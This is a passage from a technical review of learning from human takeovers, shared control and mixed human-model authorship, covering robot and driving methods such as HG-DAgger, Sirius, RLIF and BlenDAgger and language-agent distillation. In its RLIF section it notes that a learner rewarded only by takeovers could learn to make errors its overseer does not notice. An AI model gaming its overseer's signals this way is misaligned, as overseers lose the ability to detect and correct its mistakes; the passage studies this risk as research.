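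A learner may also learn to recover from mistakes without learning to avoid them. Spencer and colleagues illustrate this with a fork where turning left leads to trouble. The person lets the learner choose, takes over after a left turn and demonstrates what to do from there. HG-DAgger keeps only the person's steps, so nothing in the data favours turning right, and a learner that always turns left and then copies the recovery has a training loss of zero. Kelly and colleagues also trained their learner on ordinary demonstrations, which would normally show the right turn, so the example applies most strongly to situations that those demonstrations missed.

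Keeping the learner's steps creates the opposite problem. In 60 of the 100 near-failure steps from the earlier example, the learner carries on, and a method that copies every step trains the learner to do the same. The steps just before a takeover are especially suspect because they include the mistake that prompted it.

A learner that takes its recent history as input could learn the whole sequence of error followed by rescue. In a mixed driving run, a drift towards the verge often comes just before an expert turn back to the road, and a learner that copies both learns to make the error as well as correct it. In use, there may be no person to take over, so the learner must correct the error itself and may do so badly. Mandlekar's and Liu's teams both used recurrent networks, which can learn such sequences, but their success rates do not show whether this happened.

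### Changing the weight of each step

In intervention-weighted regression, Mandlekar and colleagues keep both parties' steps but draw half of each training batch from the human's and half from the learner's. Human steps count for more because they are rarer and tend to show how to get through a bottleneck. The learner's steps keep the new policy close to the old one. Without them, retraining can change the policy so much that it makes new kinds of mistakes that nobody has yet shown it how to correct.

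In simulation, a robot arm had to push a rod through a ring. The weighted method succeeded in 87.3% of trials, compared with 75.3% for HG-DAgger and 74.7% for a version that kept all the steps without rebalancing them. On a coffee-making task with three operators, it succeeded in 87.5%, compared with 69.6% for HG-DAgger. When Mandlekar and colleagues applied their rule to the data collected for HG-DAgger on the first task, the success rate was again 87.3%, so the method's advantage came mainly from how it used the data.

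That method still copies the mistakes the learner makes just before a takeover. Liu and colleagues' system, Sirius, gives zero weight to the last 15 learner steps before each takeover. It raises the human corrections to half of the total training weight and keeps the original demonstrations at their share of the data. The learner's other steps get the remaining weight.

For example, suppose 10% of the recorded steps are corrections, 5% come just before takeovers, 25% are demonstrations, and 60% are the learner's other steps. Each correction then counts five times, each demonstration step once, and each of the learner's other steps about 0.4 times.

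Liu and colleagues report that the full Sirius scheme raised success rates over the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots. In separate tests on two simulated tasks, performance fell when they treated the steps before takeovers like any other learner steps, and when corrections had much more or much less than half the weight. Each task had only one human operator, so another operator might need a different pre-takeover window.

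*ARMADA* reports that over three rounds of evaluation, the share of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points with its own method and by 8.8 with Sirius. However, its method needed more human help in the first round, which left more room for a reduction.

Another way to handle late takeovers is to consider versions of the person's correction that start earlier, as Ren and colleagues do with production cars. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) use a learned network to judge each step instead of using a fixed window. Their model, from the company Physical Intelligence, controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. A second network predicts how many steps remain until the task succeeds. If a learner's step leaves the robot sufficiently better placed than this network predicted, the model's input for that step includes the words "Advantage: positive", and otherwise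 "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always get the positive tag, on the assumption that people correct well.

The model can train on its own bad steps without treating them as examples to follow, because engineers supply the positive tag when the robot is operating. The tag records a step's quality rather than whether a human or the model produced it, although a negative tag does rule out a human correction.

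In folding varied laundry and making espresso, the complete method more than doubled successful tasks per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. It also learned from runs without human help, so these results do not show how much the corrections contributed. Amin and colleagues regard corrections as a way to fix large mistakes. They note that a takeover disrupts the run, that even experts correct inconsistently, and that corrections do little for subtler qualities such as speed.

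Rescues can also bias a network that predicts success. If rescued runs count as successes, a state near failure looks more promising than it would be for a robot working alone. In Liu and colleagues' data, every run succeeded because a person stepped in when necessary. A reinforcement-learning method, which learns from rewards how promising each situation is, did poorly on that data. Amin and colleagues' network should be less biased because its data also include unaided runs, some of which fail.

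### Learning from the timing itself

Spencer and colleagues' method, also called Expert Intervention Learning, uses the moments when the person does nothing as well as the takeovers. It trains a function that assigns a cost to each action in each situation, and the learner picks the cheapest action. Three rules shape the costs:

- Steps well before a takeover, or in a run without one, must cost less than a fixed threshold, since the person found them good enough.
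- The last 15 learner steps before a takeover must cost more than the threshold.
- During a takeover, the person's action must cost less than any alternative.

Sirius also uses a 15-step window, but for a different reason. Spencer and colleagues chose theirs because their car plans 15 steps ahead, so its plans have usually included a bad state for that long before the car reaches it. They judged this to matter more than the driver's reaction time.

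On the sharp corner, the method's policy had a jerkiness of 0.0135, compared with 0.0114 for the human and 0.0217 for HG-DAgger. It needed 311 human steps to stop colliding, while HG-DAgger needed 223. The driver had also trained to intervene consistently. When Spencer and colleagues used an inconsistent program as the expert in a racing game, both methods learned quickly at first but then stopped improving. The program gave very different scores to situations that looked alike, so some bad steps counted as approved and some good ones as mistakes.

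RLIF relies even more on timing. It gives the step before each takeover a reward of −1 and every other step 0, then uses reinforcement learning to find a policy that prompts fewer takeovers. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Copying the braking would teach the car to make emergency stops, but it would do better to avoid the situation. Because takeovers are the only source of reward, the value RLIF learns for a situation is in effect a forecast of future takeovers, with later ones counting for less.

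This lets the learner outperform the person correcting it, as long as that person can recognise bad driving. Luo and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking robot, using one program to decide when to take over and another to supply the corrections. The correcting program scored only about 20 on a scale where a reference expert scores 100. The learner reached 103 when the takeovers were well timed, but 34 when they were poorly timed. On a real robot arm, with a person intervening, RLIF fitted a peg into a tight hole in all 20 test trials after about 20 minutes of training.

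Under this reward, the learner gains nothing by avoiding a mistake that the person never notices. Luo and colleagues' guarantee assumes that takeovers are more likely after worse actions. A person who takes over only for visible errors would train the learner to avoid those errors, and perhaps to make less visible ones.

### Switching at random

If the person takes over with the same probability at every step, the timing of takeovers doesn't depend on the situation. When 10% of all steps are near failure, on average 10% of takeovers begin near failure too. A takeover then gives no information about the step before it, so methods such as RLIF lose the signal they need.

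Luo and colleagues compared random takeovers with triggered ones on three simulated tasks. A takeover was triggered in RLIF when the expert's action was judged clearly better than the learner's, and in HG-DAgger when the two actions differed greatly. The table gives averages over strong and weak experts. The pen scores are success rates, and the others are percentages of a reference expert's score.

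| Task | RLIF, triggered | RLIF, random | HG-DAgger, triggered | HG-DAgger, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robotic hand | 78 | 35 | 54 | 38 |
| Walking | 104 | 67 | 37 | 67 |
| Hopping | 109 | 91 | 49 | 51 |

Random timing hurt RLIF on every task, though RLIF's walking scores varied widely between runs. Results were mixed for HG-DAgger, which does not use the timing as a signal. The comparison does not isolate the effect of timing on HG-DAgger, because the expert controlled about 85% of the steps in the random condition and so supplied a lot of ordinary demonstration data.

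Surprisingly, RLIF learned something useful even from random takeovers. One possible reason is that the −1 still falls on steps the learner took, so the expert's actions look better on average. If so, random takeovers still showed whose actions were better, even though their timing no longer showed which situations were bad.

Timing takeovers with a random clock also makes data collection more dangerous. In the earlier example, the person takes over at 4.9% of steps overall but at 40% of near-failure steps. If a clock spread the same number of takeovers evenly, the chance of help at a near-failure step would fall to 4.9%, and the learner would wait about 20 steps for help on average instead of 2.5. The clock would also end human control at random, perhaps in the middle of a rescue. These dangers are serious for a car on a road but much smaller in a simulator, or for a coding agent whose work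 engineers can discard.

Engineers could add random takeovers and still let the person step in during emergencies. If the clock triggers a takeover at 5% of steps, in addition to the person's own decisions, the share of takeovers that begin near failure falls from 82% to about 45%, still far above 10%, and the number of takeovers nearly doubles. Deleting every run with an emergency takeover would not restore independence, because it would leave only the runs in which the learner happened to avoid emergencies.

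Selecting runs by their outcome causes a similar problem. RLinf's *DAgger for Embodied Policies*, the guide to a software library for training robots, describes a version of DAgger in which the expert's chance of acting at each step falls by default from 100% to a minimum of 5%. An optional setting keeps only successful runs, so it keeps a run that succeeded because the expert happened to act at a critical moment but drops one in which the learner acted then and failed. In the remaining runs, the expert therefore acts at critical moments more often than it would by chance alone.

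Timing takeovers at random does not hide who acted earlier in the run. The learner's style and mistakes remain in the prefix, and the car's position beside the verge still suggests who drove it there.

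## Shared control, where one action has two authors

Under shared control, the person and the model usually act at the same time instead of taking turns. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, trace the term to work on space robots at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s. Among 195 robotics papers from 2020 to 2024, they count 32 that blend the two inputs, 12 that pass control back and forth and 10 that divide it.

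### Blending two inputs

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, treat many kinds of assistance as cases of one formula:

executed action = (1 − α) × human's input + α × model's action

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. If a driver steers +10°, the model steers +2° and α is 0.5, the car steers 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = +6°. If α can only be 0 or 1, the formula describes a takeover scheme.

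Engineers can fix α or let it rise with the model's confidence. In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (2012), Dragan and Srinivasa had a robot arm guess which object a person was reaching for. Its confidence was 1 − d/D, where d is the distance to the object and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. A "timid" setting kept α below 1, while an "aggressive" one gave the robot full control once its confidence passed a threshold.

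Eight students tried both settings. Every student was faster with aggressive help when the object was hard to reach and the robot had guessed correctly, but timid help was faster when the robot had guessed wrongly. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that aggressive help saves time overall only if the robot is wrong in fewer than 16% of cases.

Smith and colleagues' BlenDAgger raises α when the person and the model push in similar directions and when the current camera view resembles the training data. It lowers α when the person pushes hard. If the person and the model agree perfectly and the model's confidence is 0.9, the formula gives a target α of 0.64 for a push at 30% of full strength and less than 0.001 for a push at 80%. The system calculates α separately for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, and smooths it over time.

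### When the model edits the input

Blending combines two separate actions. *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (2023) contrasts it with policy shaping, in which the person's input goes into the model and only the model's output reaches the robot.

In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) built a "copilot" of this kind. It estimates the value of every available action, discards those that are much worse than the best, and executes the remaining action closest to the person's. For example, suppose the worst steering angle scores 0, +2° scores 100, +6° scores 70 and +10° scores 30. If the copilot keeps only actions that score at least 60% of the best score, it steers +6° when the driver steers +10°.

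They tested the copilot on a game in which a spacecraft must land at a marked site that the copilot cannot see. A simulated pilot with slow reactions landed successfully in 15% of attempts and crashed in 75%. With the copilot, it succeeded in 29% and crashed in 19%. The copilot alone succeeded in 3%, because it had no pilot inputs from which to infer the site. All 12 human players also landed more often and crashed less with the copilot's help.

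The executed actions in these runs therefore depend on the pilot's knowledge of the site, even where the copilot overrode the pilot. A learner trained to copy those actions would need another way to find out where to land.

Because diffusion policies work by removing noise, they can also edit a person's input. In *Human-Agent Joint Learning for Efficient Robot Manipulation Skill Acquisition*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2024) add noise to the person's command and have the model remove it. The more noise they add, the less of the original command remains, and with enough noise the model in effect writes a new one. Ten people used the system to collect demonstrations with a simulated robotic hand. On a pick-and-place task, their success rates rose from about 50% without help to about 90% with it.

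### Which number to store

An engineer training the next model on the steering example can choose from three targets: the driver's +10°, the model's +2° and the executed +6°. The model already steers +2° here, so that target would teach it nothing. The choice between the other two depends on what the driver wanted.

| Stored target | The driver wants +10° and ignores the model | The driver wants +6° and steers further to offset the model |
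|---|---|---|
| Human's input, +10° | The model learns the right angle | The model learns to turn too far |
| Executed action, +6° | The model learns to turn too little | The model learns the right angle |

The log looks the same in both cases. The executed action produced the path the car took, so a model that copies a successful run exactly should also succeed. But the driver's input may work only in combination with the model's.

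BlenDAgger stores the executed action. After five rounds of corrections by experienced operators, its policy scooped almonds into a bag in 50% of trials, compared with 15% for HG-DAgger. For putting a can in a cupboard, the rates were 70% and 40%.

Smith and colleagues also compared training targets on a simulated coffee-making task. In one version, the robot still executed blended actions, but the model trained only on the human part of each.

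| Control during corrections | Training target | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human only (HG-DAgger) | Human's action | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Blended | Executed action | 8% | 15% | 27% |
| Blended | Human part only | 0% | 5% | 23% |

Blended targets did better in every round, but the final gap of four points could be due to chance. Both versions with blended control were far ahead of HG-DAgger in the last round. On this one task, the choice of target seems to have mattered less than the blending itself, which also changes the situations the robot reaches. In the wider experiments, BlenDAgger's corrections began and ended more smoothly and stayed closer to paths in the existing training data.

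### Training on the model's own output

An executed action contains some of the model's output, so training on it partly trains the model to reproduce that output. Suppose the driver always steers +10° and engineers train each new model only on the latest executed actions. With the model's weight α at 0.5, its angle goes from 2° to 6°, 8°, 9° and 9.5° over four rounds, halving the distance to the driver's angle each time. With α at 0.9, it reaches only about 4.8° after four rounds, because each target gives nine tenths of the weight to the previous model's angle.

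These figures assume that the driver keeps correcting. If the driver decides that 6° is close enough and starts to follow the model, every later target will also be 6°. The log will show perfect agreement but contain no new human judgement about the angle.

Some rules for setting α could make this more likely. One option in Luo and colleagues' diffusion system gives the model more control when the person's last command agreed with the executed action, so following the model also increases its control. In BlenDAgger, confidence depends on how closely an observation resembles the training data, so it can rise in a situation that earlier rounds covered even if the model learned the wrong action there.

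Storing the driver's raw input avoids copying the model directly, but causes a different problem if the driver compensates for the model. Suppose the driver wants +6° and α is 0.5. The driver steers +10° to offset the model's +2°, and the next model learns to steer +10°. The driver must now steer +2° to get +6°, so a model trained only on the new data returns to +2°. The model's angle keeps alternating between the two values, and the swings grow if α is above 0.5. Pooling the data from all rounds, as DAgger does, would average the 10° and 2° to give the correct 6°.

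Engineers limit this feedback by including data from people working alone. In its real-robot experiments, BlenDAgger draws half of each training sample from the original human demonstrations. Smith and colleagues also left out stretches where the robot acted without correction, because training on them made the policy worse. Luo and colleagues start with manual demonstrations, use the resulting assistant to help collect more, retrain on both sets and repeat until the assistant can work alone. They report that the assisted data was about as useful for training as manual data, so reusing some of a model's output doesn't always do noticeable harm.

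### Authorship by degree

A label that marks each step as either human or model cannot describe a blended action. In the steering example, the driver's weighted input contributes 5° of the 6° steering angle and the model's contributes 1°, although α gives them equal weight. Without the model the car would have steered +10°, and without the driver +2°. The weights, the contributions and the angles without each party are all reasonable measures of responsibility for the action, but they measure different things.

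The executed angle alone doesn't settle any of them. With α at 0.5, the car also steers +6° if both parties choose +6°, or if the driver holds the wheel straight and the model steers +12°. To know what each party contributed, an engineer must save both inputs and α. BlenDAgger uses a different α for each group of movements, so the model may control most of a gripper's rotation while the person controls its height.

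The person's and the model's shares of an action are harder to define when the model edits the person's input. Reddy and colleagues' copilot gives no fixed weight to that input. It may execute the input unchanged or replace it completely, and the replacement still depends on what the person did. To measure the person's influence, an engineer would have to rerun the copilot with other inputs and see whether its action changed.

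Methods that infer from an action whether the human or the model took it also need to allow for a blend of the two, because a blended action can be one that neither would be likely to take alone.

### People adapt to the help

Saving the person's raw input doesn't recover what that person would have done without help. Kelly and colleagues note that pilots often sense when an automatic system is altering their commands and respond more forcefully, which can leave the pilot and the system working against each other. BlenDAgger's rule for α gives people a practical reason to push harder, since doing so gains them control.

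In their 2012 study, Dragan and Srinivasa saw people adapt to the robot's help in several ways. When the aggressive robot headed for the wrong object, people quickly pushed against its motion to regain control. Those pushes show that the robot was wrong, but they are poor examples of how to reach the right object. People also moved less precisely under aggressive help, which made their goals harder to predict. Some followed the robot's motion without realising that they were no longer in control.

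In a small test with a real drone, Reddy and colleagues found that a copilot clearly changed the commands people gave. Four people had to land the drone on a pad with its camera facing a chosen object. The copilot was given the pad's location but not which object to face. It flew the drone whenever the person pressed no keys and otherwise passed the person's commands through unchanged, so this was closer to switching than to blending. People flying alone gave commands at a steady rate throughout. With the copilot, they turned the camera towards the object and then mostly let the copilot fly to the pad. A model that learned only from their key presses in these assisted flights would aim the camera well but would have few examples of how to land.

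Smith and colleagues argue that BlenDAgger's gains do not depend on people adapting to its particular rule for α, because other rules also worked. With α fixed at 0.5, the coffee-making policy reached 15% by the third round, below the full method's 27% but above HG-DAgger's 5%. The rule made a bigger difference to how the robot felt to control. The robot took a median of 0.20 seconds to roughly follow a correction with the full method and 1.15 seconds with the fixed α. Two of the authors provided the expert corrections, and the 14 novices each took part in only one session, so how people adapt over longer use is still unknown.

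### Letting a model move the fingers

Shared control can also have the person and the model control different parts of the robot's body. This helps with robotic hands, whose many joints are tiring for a person to control while also moving the robot's arm.

In *NestDex* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), an operator moved a seven-joint robot arm by moving a matching arm, while a learned policy controlled the hand's 20 joints. The operator used a single lever to move the hand forwards or backwards through an action such as a grasp, and the policy adjusted the fingers according to their positions and the forces on them. A vision-language model used images from a wrist camera to select the hand skill for each stage.

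The team first trained a hand policy for each skill on ten recordings of a person's hand movements, which a program had translated into robot movements. They then used the assisted runs to train a separate policy that controls both arm and hand without the operator or the original hand policies.

An operator made 20 attempts at each of six tasks with this system and 20 with AnyTeleop, which copies the operator's finger movements from a camera. Every assisted attempt succeeded. AnyTeleop's success rate ranged from 0% to 75%, and it never managed to make toast or file paper in a binder. The assisted data also trained better policies, even when both sources supplied 20 successful runs:

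| Task | Policy trained on AnyTeleop runs | Policy trained on assisted runs |
|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a bin | 40% | 60% |
| Move two blocks at once | 20% | 80% |
| Move an ingredient and a pot | 75% | 85% |

When Zhao and colleagues also compressed the hand commands into ten numbers, success rates for assisted data rose to 75%, 90% and 100%. The comparison involved only one operator, but the gains suggest that targets partly produced by a model can be better than purely human ones when the human has a poor interface.

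In this dataset, the arm commands come from the person and the finger commands from the hand policy, so a provenance label would have to apply to each joint instead of each step. Even per-joint labels would not fully separate the person's contribution from the policy's, because the operator uses a lever to control when the fingers close and may position the arm to suit a grasp the hand policy can perform.

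Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divide control similarly in *End-to-End Dexterous Arm-Hand VLA Policies via Shared Autonomy*. A person guides the arm with a virtual-reality controller while a model moves a hand with 12 joints. The resulting policy grasped more than 50 different objects with a success rate of about 90%.

The final policy learned its finger movements only indirectly from human demonstrations. Cui and colleagues first trained a simple grasping policy on 150 human demonstrations and 68 runs by a hand-written controller. That policy collected data to train the hand model, which then supplied the finger targets for the final policy. The hand model also used touch sensors in the fingertips, but Cui and colleagues list only images, instructions and joint positions as inputs to the final policy, so it has to infer from those how firmly to grip.

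## Switching authors inside a language agent's run

In each turn, a language agent writes some reasoning, issues a command and reads the result. The environment doesn't change between turns, so another model or a person can take over then without the jolt of grabbing the steering wheel of a moving car. But every earlier turn, including those the first author wrote, stays in the agent's input in full for the rest of the run.

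### A handover at a random turn

Lauffer and colleagues call their method on-policy expert corrections. It produces training runs for an agent that fixes bugs in software projects:

1. Draw a turn for the switch, uniformly from 0 to 30.
2. Let the learner work until that turn.
3. Rewrite the history in the stronger model's format, including the instructions and earlier commands, without mentioning the change of author.
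4. Let the stronger model work until it submits a fix or runs out of turns.
5. Run the project's tests, and discard the run if any of them fail.
6. Convert the run to the learner's format and train the learner on the stronger model's turns only.

If the learner submits a fix before the switch, the run contains no turns to train on, so it is dropped too. In one successful run, the learner spent 29 turns searching for a bug without finding it. The stronger model then found the bug, wrote a fix and tested it.

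DAgger would instead query the stronger model for one action at each of the learner's turns. The agent might never execute those actions, so the tests could not show whether they were good. Letting the stronger model finish the run gives a result to test, but DAgger's guarantee no longer applies because the learner's actions no longer determine which situations arise after the switch.

In the main experiment, the learner was the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, which had already trained on 2,000 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the stronger model. The test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

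| Further training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full demonstrations | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 demonstrations | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 demonstrations | 40.0% |
| Corrected runs, with the learner's turns unmasked | 31.8% |
| Corrected runs, with repetitive runs left in | 36.4% |

The best mixture is about the same size as the set of 3,000 demonstrations, so its advantage did not come from extra runs. The four-point gap is 20 problems, and part of it could be due to chance. Differences in test set-up shift scores about as much. An existing model trained on about 5,000 demonstrations solved 36.4% of problems when Lauffer and colleagues tested it, but its makers had reported 40.2%. These results are for small open models in 2025, so the comparisons between training sets are more useful now than the scores.

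Later switches seemed to help slightly. The team made three training sets of equal size, with switches at turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30. The resulting models solved 31%, 32.4% and 32.6% of problems, respectively. The evidence is weak, because the first and last differ by only eight problems. The model trained on the earliest switches did no better than the untrained model, which solved 31.2%.

The filter for repetitive runs had a clearer effect. It removes a run if the agent takes an identical action three times in a row or issues at least 20 file-reading commands in a row. For the 32B learner, it removed only 3.6% of the runs, all of which had passed the tests, yet leaving them in lowered the score by 3.6 points. For a 7B learner, the filter removed 8.5% of runs, and without it the score on SWE-bench Lite, another set of software problems, fell from 17% to 11%, below the 13.3% before training.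 Since the learner's own turns were masked, one possible explanation is that the stronger model sometimes continued a loop already in the history.

### Continuing the errors or the corrections

Loss masking leaves a turn in the input but removes it from the training target. If aₜ is the text of turn t and hₜ is everything before it, the loss is

L = −Σ mₜ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

where mₜ is 1 for the stronger model's turns and 0 for the learner's.

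Suppose the learner spends its first 12 turns reading the wrong file, and the stronger model opens the right one at turn 13. At each turn from 2 to 13, the history contains only reads of the wrong file. Without masking, 11 of the 12 training targets for these turns are to read the wrong file again, and one is to open the right file. A learner that treats these histories alike would learn to open the right file about 8% of the time. With masking, opening the right file is the only target left.

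This fits the result for the 32B learner, where leaving the turns unmasked removed nearly all of the gain. Lauffer and colleagues also had GPT-5 sort the failed runs by cause. Among the wrong fixes that the agents submitted, GPT-5 attributed 47.0% to a failure to follow instructions for the model trained without masking, compared with 24.2% for the best model and 40.8% for the untrained learner. Training without masking therefore did not reduce this fault and may have made it worse.

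Masking made no difference to the 7B learner, which scored 17% either way. The harm to the 32B learner is harder to explain than the example suggests. It got much worse when it trained only on its own successful runs, even with repetitive ones removed. That is unexpected, because a model's probabilities already match a fair sample of its own text, so training on one should barely change it. Selecting runs by their final result keeps the mistakes made along the way, but that alone does not explain why the model became worse than before.

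### What a visible change of author can still teach

Masking leaves the learner's turns in its context, so the learner may still detect a sudden rise in competence when the author changes. Converting both parties' turns to one format removes the most obvious clue to the switch, but differences in style and skill remain.

If the learner takes the first 15 turns of a run and the stronger model takes the next 25, only the first of those 25 targets directly follows the learner's work. The other 24 follow at least one turn by the stronger model. A learner that can tell the stronger model's turns from its own could therefore learn mainly to continue good work, and get little practice at continuing from its own turns, even though all the earlier turns are its own in use.

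Switching at random also limits the risk that a mistake becomes a sign that the stronger model is about to take over. But the selection of runs weakens this protection. Late switches occur only in runs that the learner did not finish quickly, and the tests remove runs whose early mistakes the stronger model could not repair. The training data therefore make mistakes look more repairable than they are.

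Hiding the change of author from the stronger model may help here. If the model treats the earlier turns as its own, it will write about their mistakes as its own, which is how the learner should treat them when it works alone.

### How far the histories drift apart

Lauffer and colleagues measured the mismatch between learner and demonstrator directly. They had Claude and two learners trained on its runs each attempt ten problems 50 times. An embedding model converted the history at each turn into a list of 4,096 numbers, with similar histories getting similar lists. They then used the Fréchet distance to compare the average and spread of each learner's lists with those of Claude's.

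The distance dipped until about turn 10, then rose sharply until turn 30 and more slowly after that. It stayed very low between different samples of Claude's own runs, so the length of the histories alone does not explain the rise, and imitation had not removed the drift that theory predicts.

The measure does not separate differences that matter from those that don't. A learner that phrases its reasoning differently adds to the distance at every turn, even if it opens the same files. Because each history contains all the earlier ones, an early detour still adds to the distance many turns later. The distance therefore depends as much on how recognisable the learner's history is as on how badly the learner is doing.

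### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation avoids switching authors because the learner writes the whole run and the demonstrator, or teacher, only scores each token. *On-Policy Distillation*, a guide from the AI company Thinking Machines, cites DAgger as an inspiration. It compares ordinary cloning to watching a grandmaster play from positions a novice never reaches, and on-policy distillation to having a coach grade each of the novice's own moves.

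The score for a token x after prefix h is

log π_T(x | h) − log π(x | h)

where π_T is the teacher's policy and π the learner's. If the learner gave a word a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the score is −2.3, and training makes the word less likely. If the learner gave it 20% and the teacher gives it 60%, the score is +1.1. Some versions compare the two models' probabilities for many possible tokens at each position, not just the one the learner wrote. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the single-token version as the lightest and most common.

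The teacher responds to the prefix the learner wrote, so the method avoids the flaw in scheduled sampling, where the recorded next word may not fit the words before it. It is DAgger with β at 0, except that the teacher supplies probabilities instead of a single correct action.

The score is also the log-likelihood ratio used earlier to identify a text's author, so training to raise it removes evidence that the learner wrote the text. If the training succeeded completely, word choice would no longer distinguish the learner from its teacher.

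The method can take much less computation than further cloning or reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines used it to raise an 8B model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. They estimate that reaching 70% by further cloning would have taken about 2 million prompts in total and 9 to 30 times as much computation. The Qwen3 team reported 74.4% on the same problems after 1,800 hours of processor time with the method, compared with 67.6% after 17,920 hours of reinforcement learning.

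One limit is that a language model that reads a mistaken argument may predict its mistaken conclusion, whereas a demonstrator in a car would steer back to the road. In one of the guide's examples, the learner is asked how many ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan and treats the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher heavily penalises the words that begin the wrong line of thought, but not the wrong final answer, because it follows naturally from what came before.

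The problem is worse when the learner writes something the teacher would never encounter. In *Speculative Knowledge Distillation*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2024) show a small learner's translation from Assamese that keeps repeating "in the past". The teacher's probabilities after such a prefix are a poor guide to translation. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* adds that the teacher and learner need compatible ways of thinking, and that a higher-scoring teacher must also have abilities that are new to the learner.

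### Mixing authors token by token

Xu and colleagues therefore let the teacher edit the text as the learner writes it. The learner proposes each token, and the teacher replaces any that is not among its own 25 most likely choices. A 2B learner trained this way scored 75.3 on a measure of translation quality, compared with 36.1 for on-policy distillation. When both methods started from a learner already fine-tuned on translations, the scores were 75.0 and 74.6, so most of the benefit came from helping a learner that could not yet produce usable text.

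Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpolated Policy Distillation*, return to DAgger's coin toss and apply it to every token. The next token comes from the mixture

m(x | h) = (1 − γ) π(x | h) + γ π_T(x | h)

The learner drafts a block of tokens and the teacher checks them together, which avoids the wait at every token that tossing a coin for each one would require. The program accepts a token with probability 1 − γ + γ π_T/π, or always if that exceeds 1. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the block and draws a replacement from the tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the learner does. The resulting text has exactly the same distribution as if a coin were tossed at each token.

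Two runs can be statistically identical even though the share of tokens recorded as the teacher's is very different. In the two-word example, the learner writes "begin" 60% of the time and the teacher 50%, so the total variation distance between them is 0.1. With γ at 0.1, a coin toss would assign 10% of the tokens to the teacher. Under the checking scheme, the chance of a rejection is γ times the total variation distance, so only 1% of tokens count as the teacher's. Authorship therefore depends on the sampling procedure and can't be determined from the text alone.

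Shi and colleagues use the record in training. Accepted tokens get the teacher's score, and replacements are ordinary targets for the learner to copy. The label affects the loss but never enters the learner's input. They compared four ways of producing the text, with average accuracy on two different sets of mathematics tests:

| Method | Who writes | 0.6B learner | 1.7B learner |
|---|---|---|---|
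| On-policy distillation | Learner only | 27.8% | 14.7% |
| Speculative knowledge distillation | Teacher replaces tokens it ranks low | 28.3% | 12.1% |
| Relay-OPD | Teacher takes over for a stretch after a failed prefix | 37.0% | 15.7% |
| Interpolated policy distillation | Mixture at every token, γ = 0.1 | 38.5% | 16.6% |

The last two methods performed similarly, and Relay-OPD ran with its own recommended settings because its training collapsed under the settings used for the other methods. For a stronger learner, the gain over on-policy distillation was only 0.8 points, from 41.4% to 42.2%. A simpler version that used the teacher's score for every token, whoever wrote it, kept most of the improvement. The mixed text therefore seems to matter more than treating the two authors' tokens differently.

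This is consistent with the case for masking, because masking protects against copying, and a learner that gets a low score for a bad token is not being trained to copy it. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, an October 2026 study of handovers during distillation, therefore keeps both authors' tokens in the loss.

A single token from the teacher may be enough to make a failed run succeed. *TISD* (2026) takes failed runs, changes one token to the teacher's preferred choice and lets the learner write the rest. For an 8B learner, 9.9% of the new attempts succeeded, compared with 1.7% when the original token was kept. For a 1.7B learner, both rates were 1.5%. The comparison favours the teacher somewhat, because the original token comes from a run already known to have failed. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a fairer baseline, in which the learner chooses that token again.

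### Mixing authors turn by turn

In *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) choose randomly between teacher and learner once per turn, because each turn is a complete command that changes the agent's surroundings. They found that the teacher assigned lower probability to the learner's text from turn to turn, and that further training hardly raised it. They conclude that the teacher's guidance becomes unreliable late in a run. Low probability alone does not prove this, because a good teacher should also assign low probability to mistakes.

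The method starts with the teacher taking every turn and lowers the teacher's share to zero over the first 80% of training. On the learner's turns, the loss penalises text to which the teacher assigns low probability. On the teacher's turns, it penalises the learner for assigning too little probability to what the teacher wrote. Swapping the two losses cut the success rate of a 1.7B learner from 19.9% to 15.5%.

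The tasks were household chores in a text game, simulated science experiments and online shopping. The table shows the 1.7B learner's average score, which includes partial credit, and its average success rate, which counts only fully completed tasks.

| Teacher's share of turns in training | Score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3 | 16.1% |
| 25% throughout | 34.4 | 16.1% |
| 50% throughout | 35.2 | 15.6% |
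| 75% throughout | 35.9 | 14.8% |
| 100%, falling to none | 37.9 | 19.9% |

Among runs with a fixed teacher share, larger shares raised the score but lowered the success rate. Li and colleagues suggest that the learner picked up parts of the teacher's behaviour but not how to recover on its own. They also tested AdaSwitch, which has the teacher write the rest of the text after the learner's first large deviation. It reached only 15.5%, which they attribute to the teacher always writing the end. On-policy expert corrections use the same one-way handover, so this result supports the worry about too few targets after the learner's own turns, though the tasks and losses differ.

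The learner's opening also has to be short enough to leave room for a repair. *PIVOT* (2026) reports that a teacher's guidance works better when it builds on the learner's partial solution than when it builds on the teacher's own opening. But after a long opening, the run may reach its length limit before the learner can finish the revised solution. The slight advantage Lauffer found for late switches need not contradict this, because the stronger model finished those runs.

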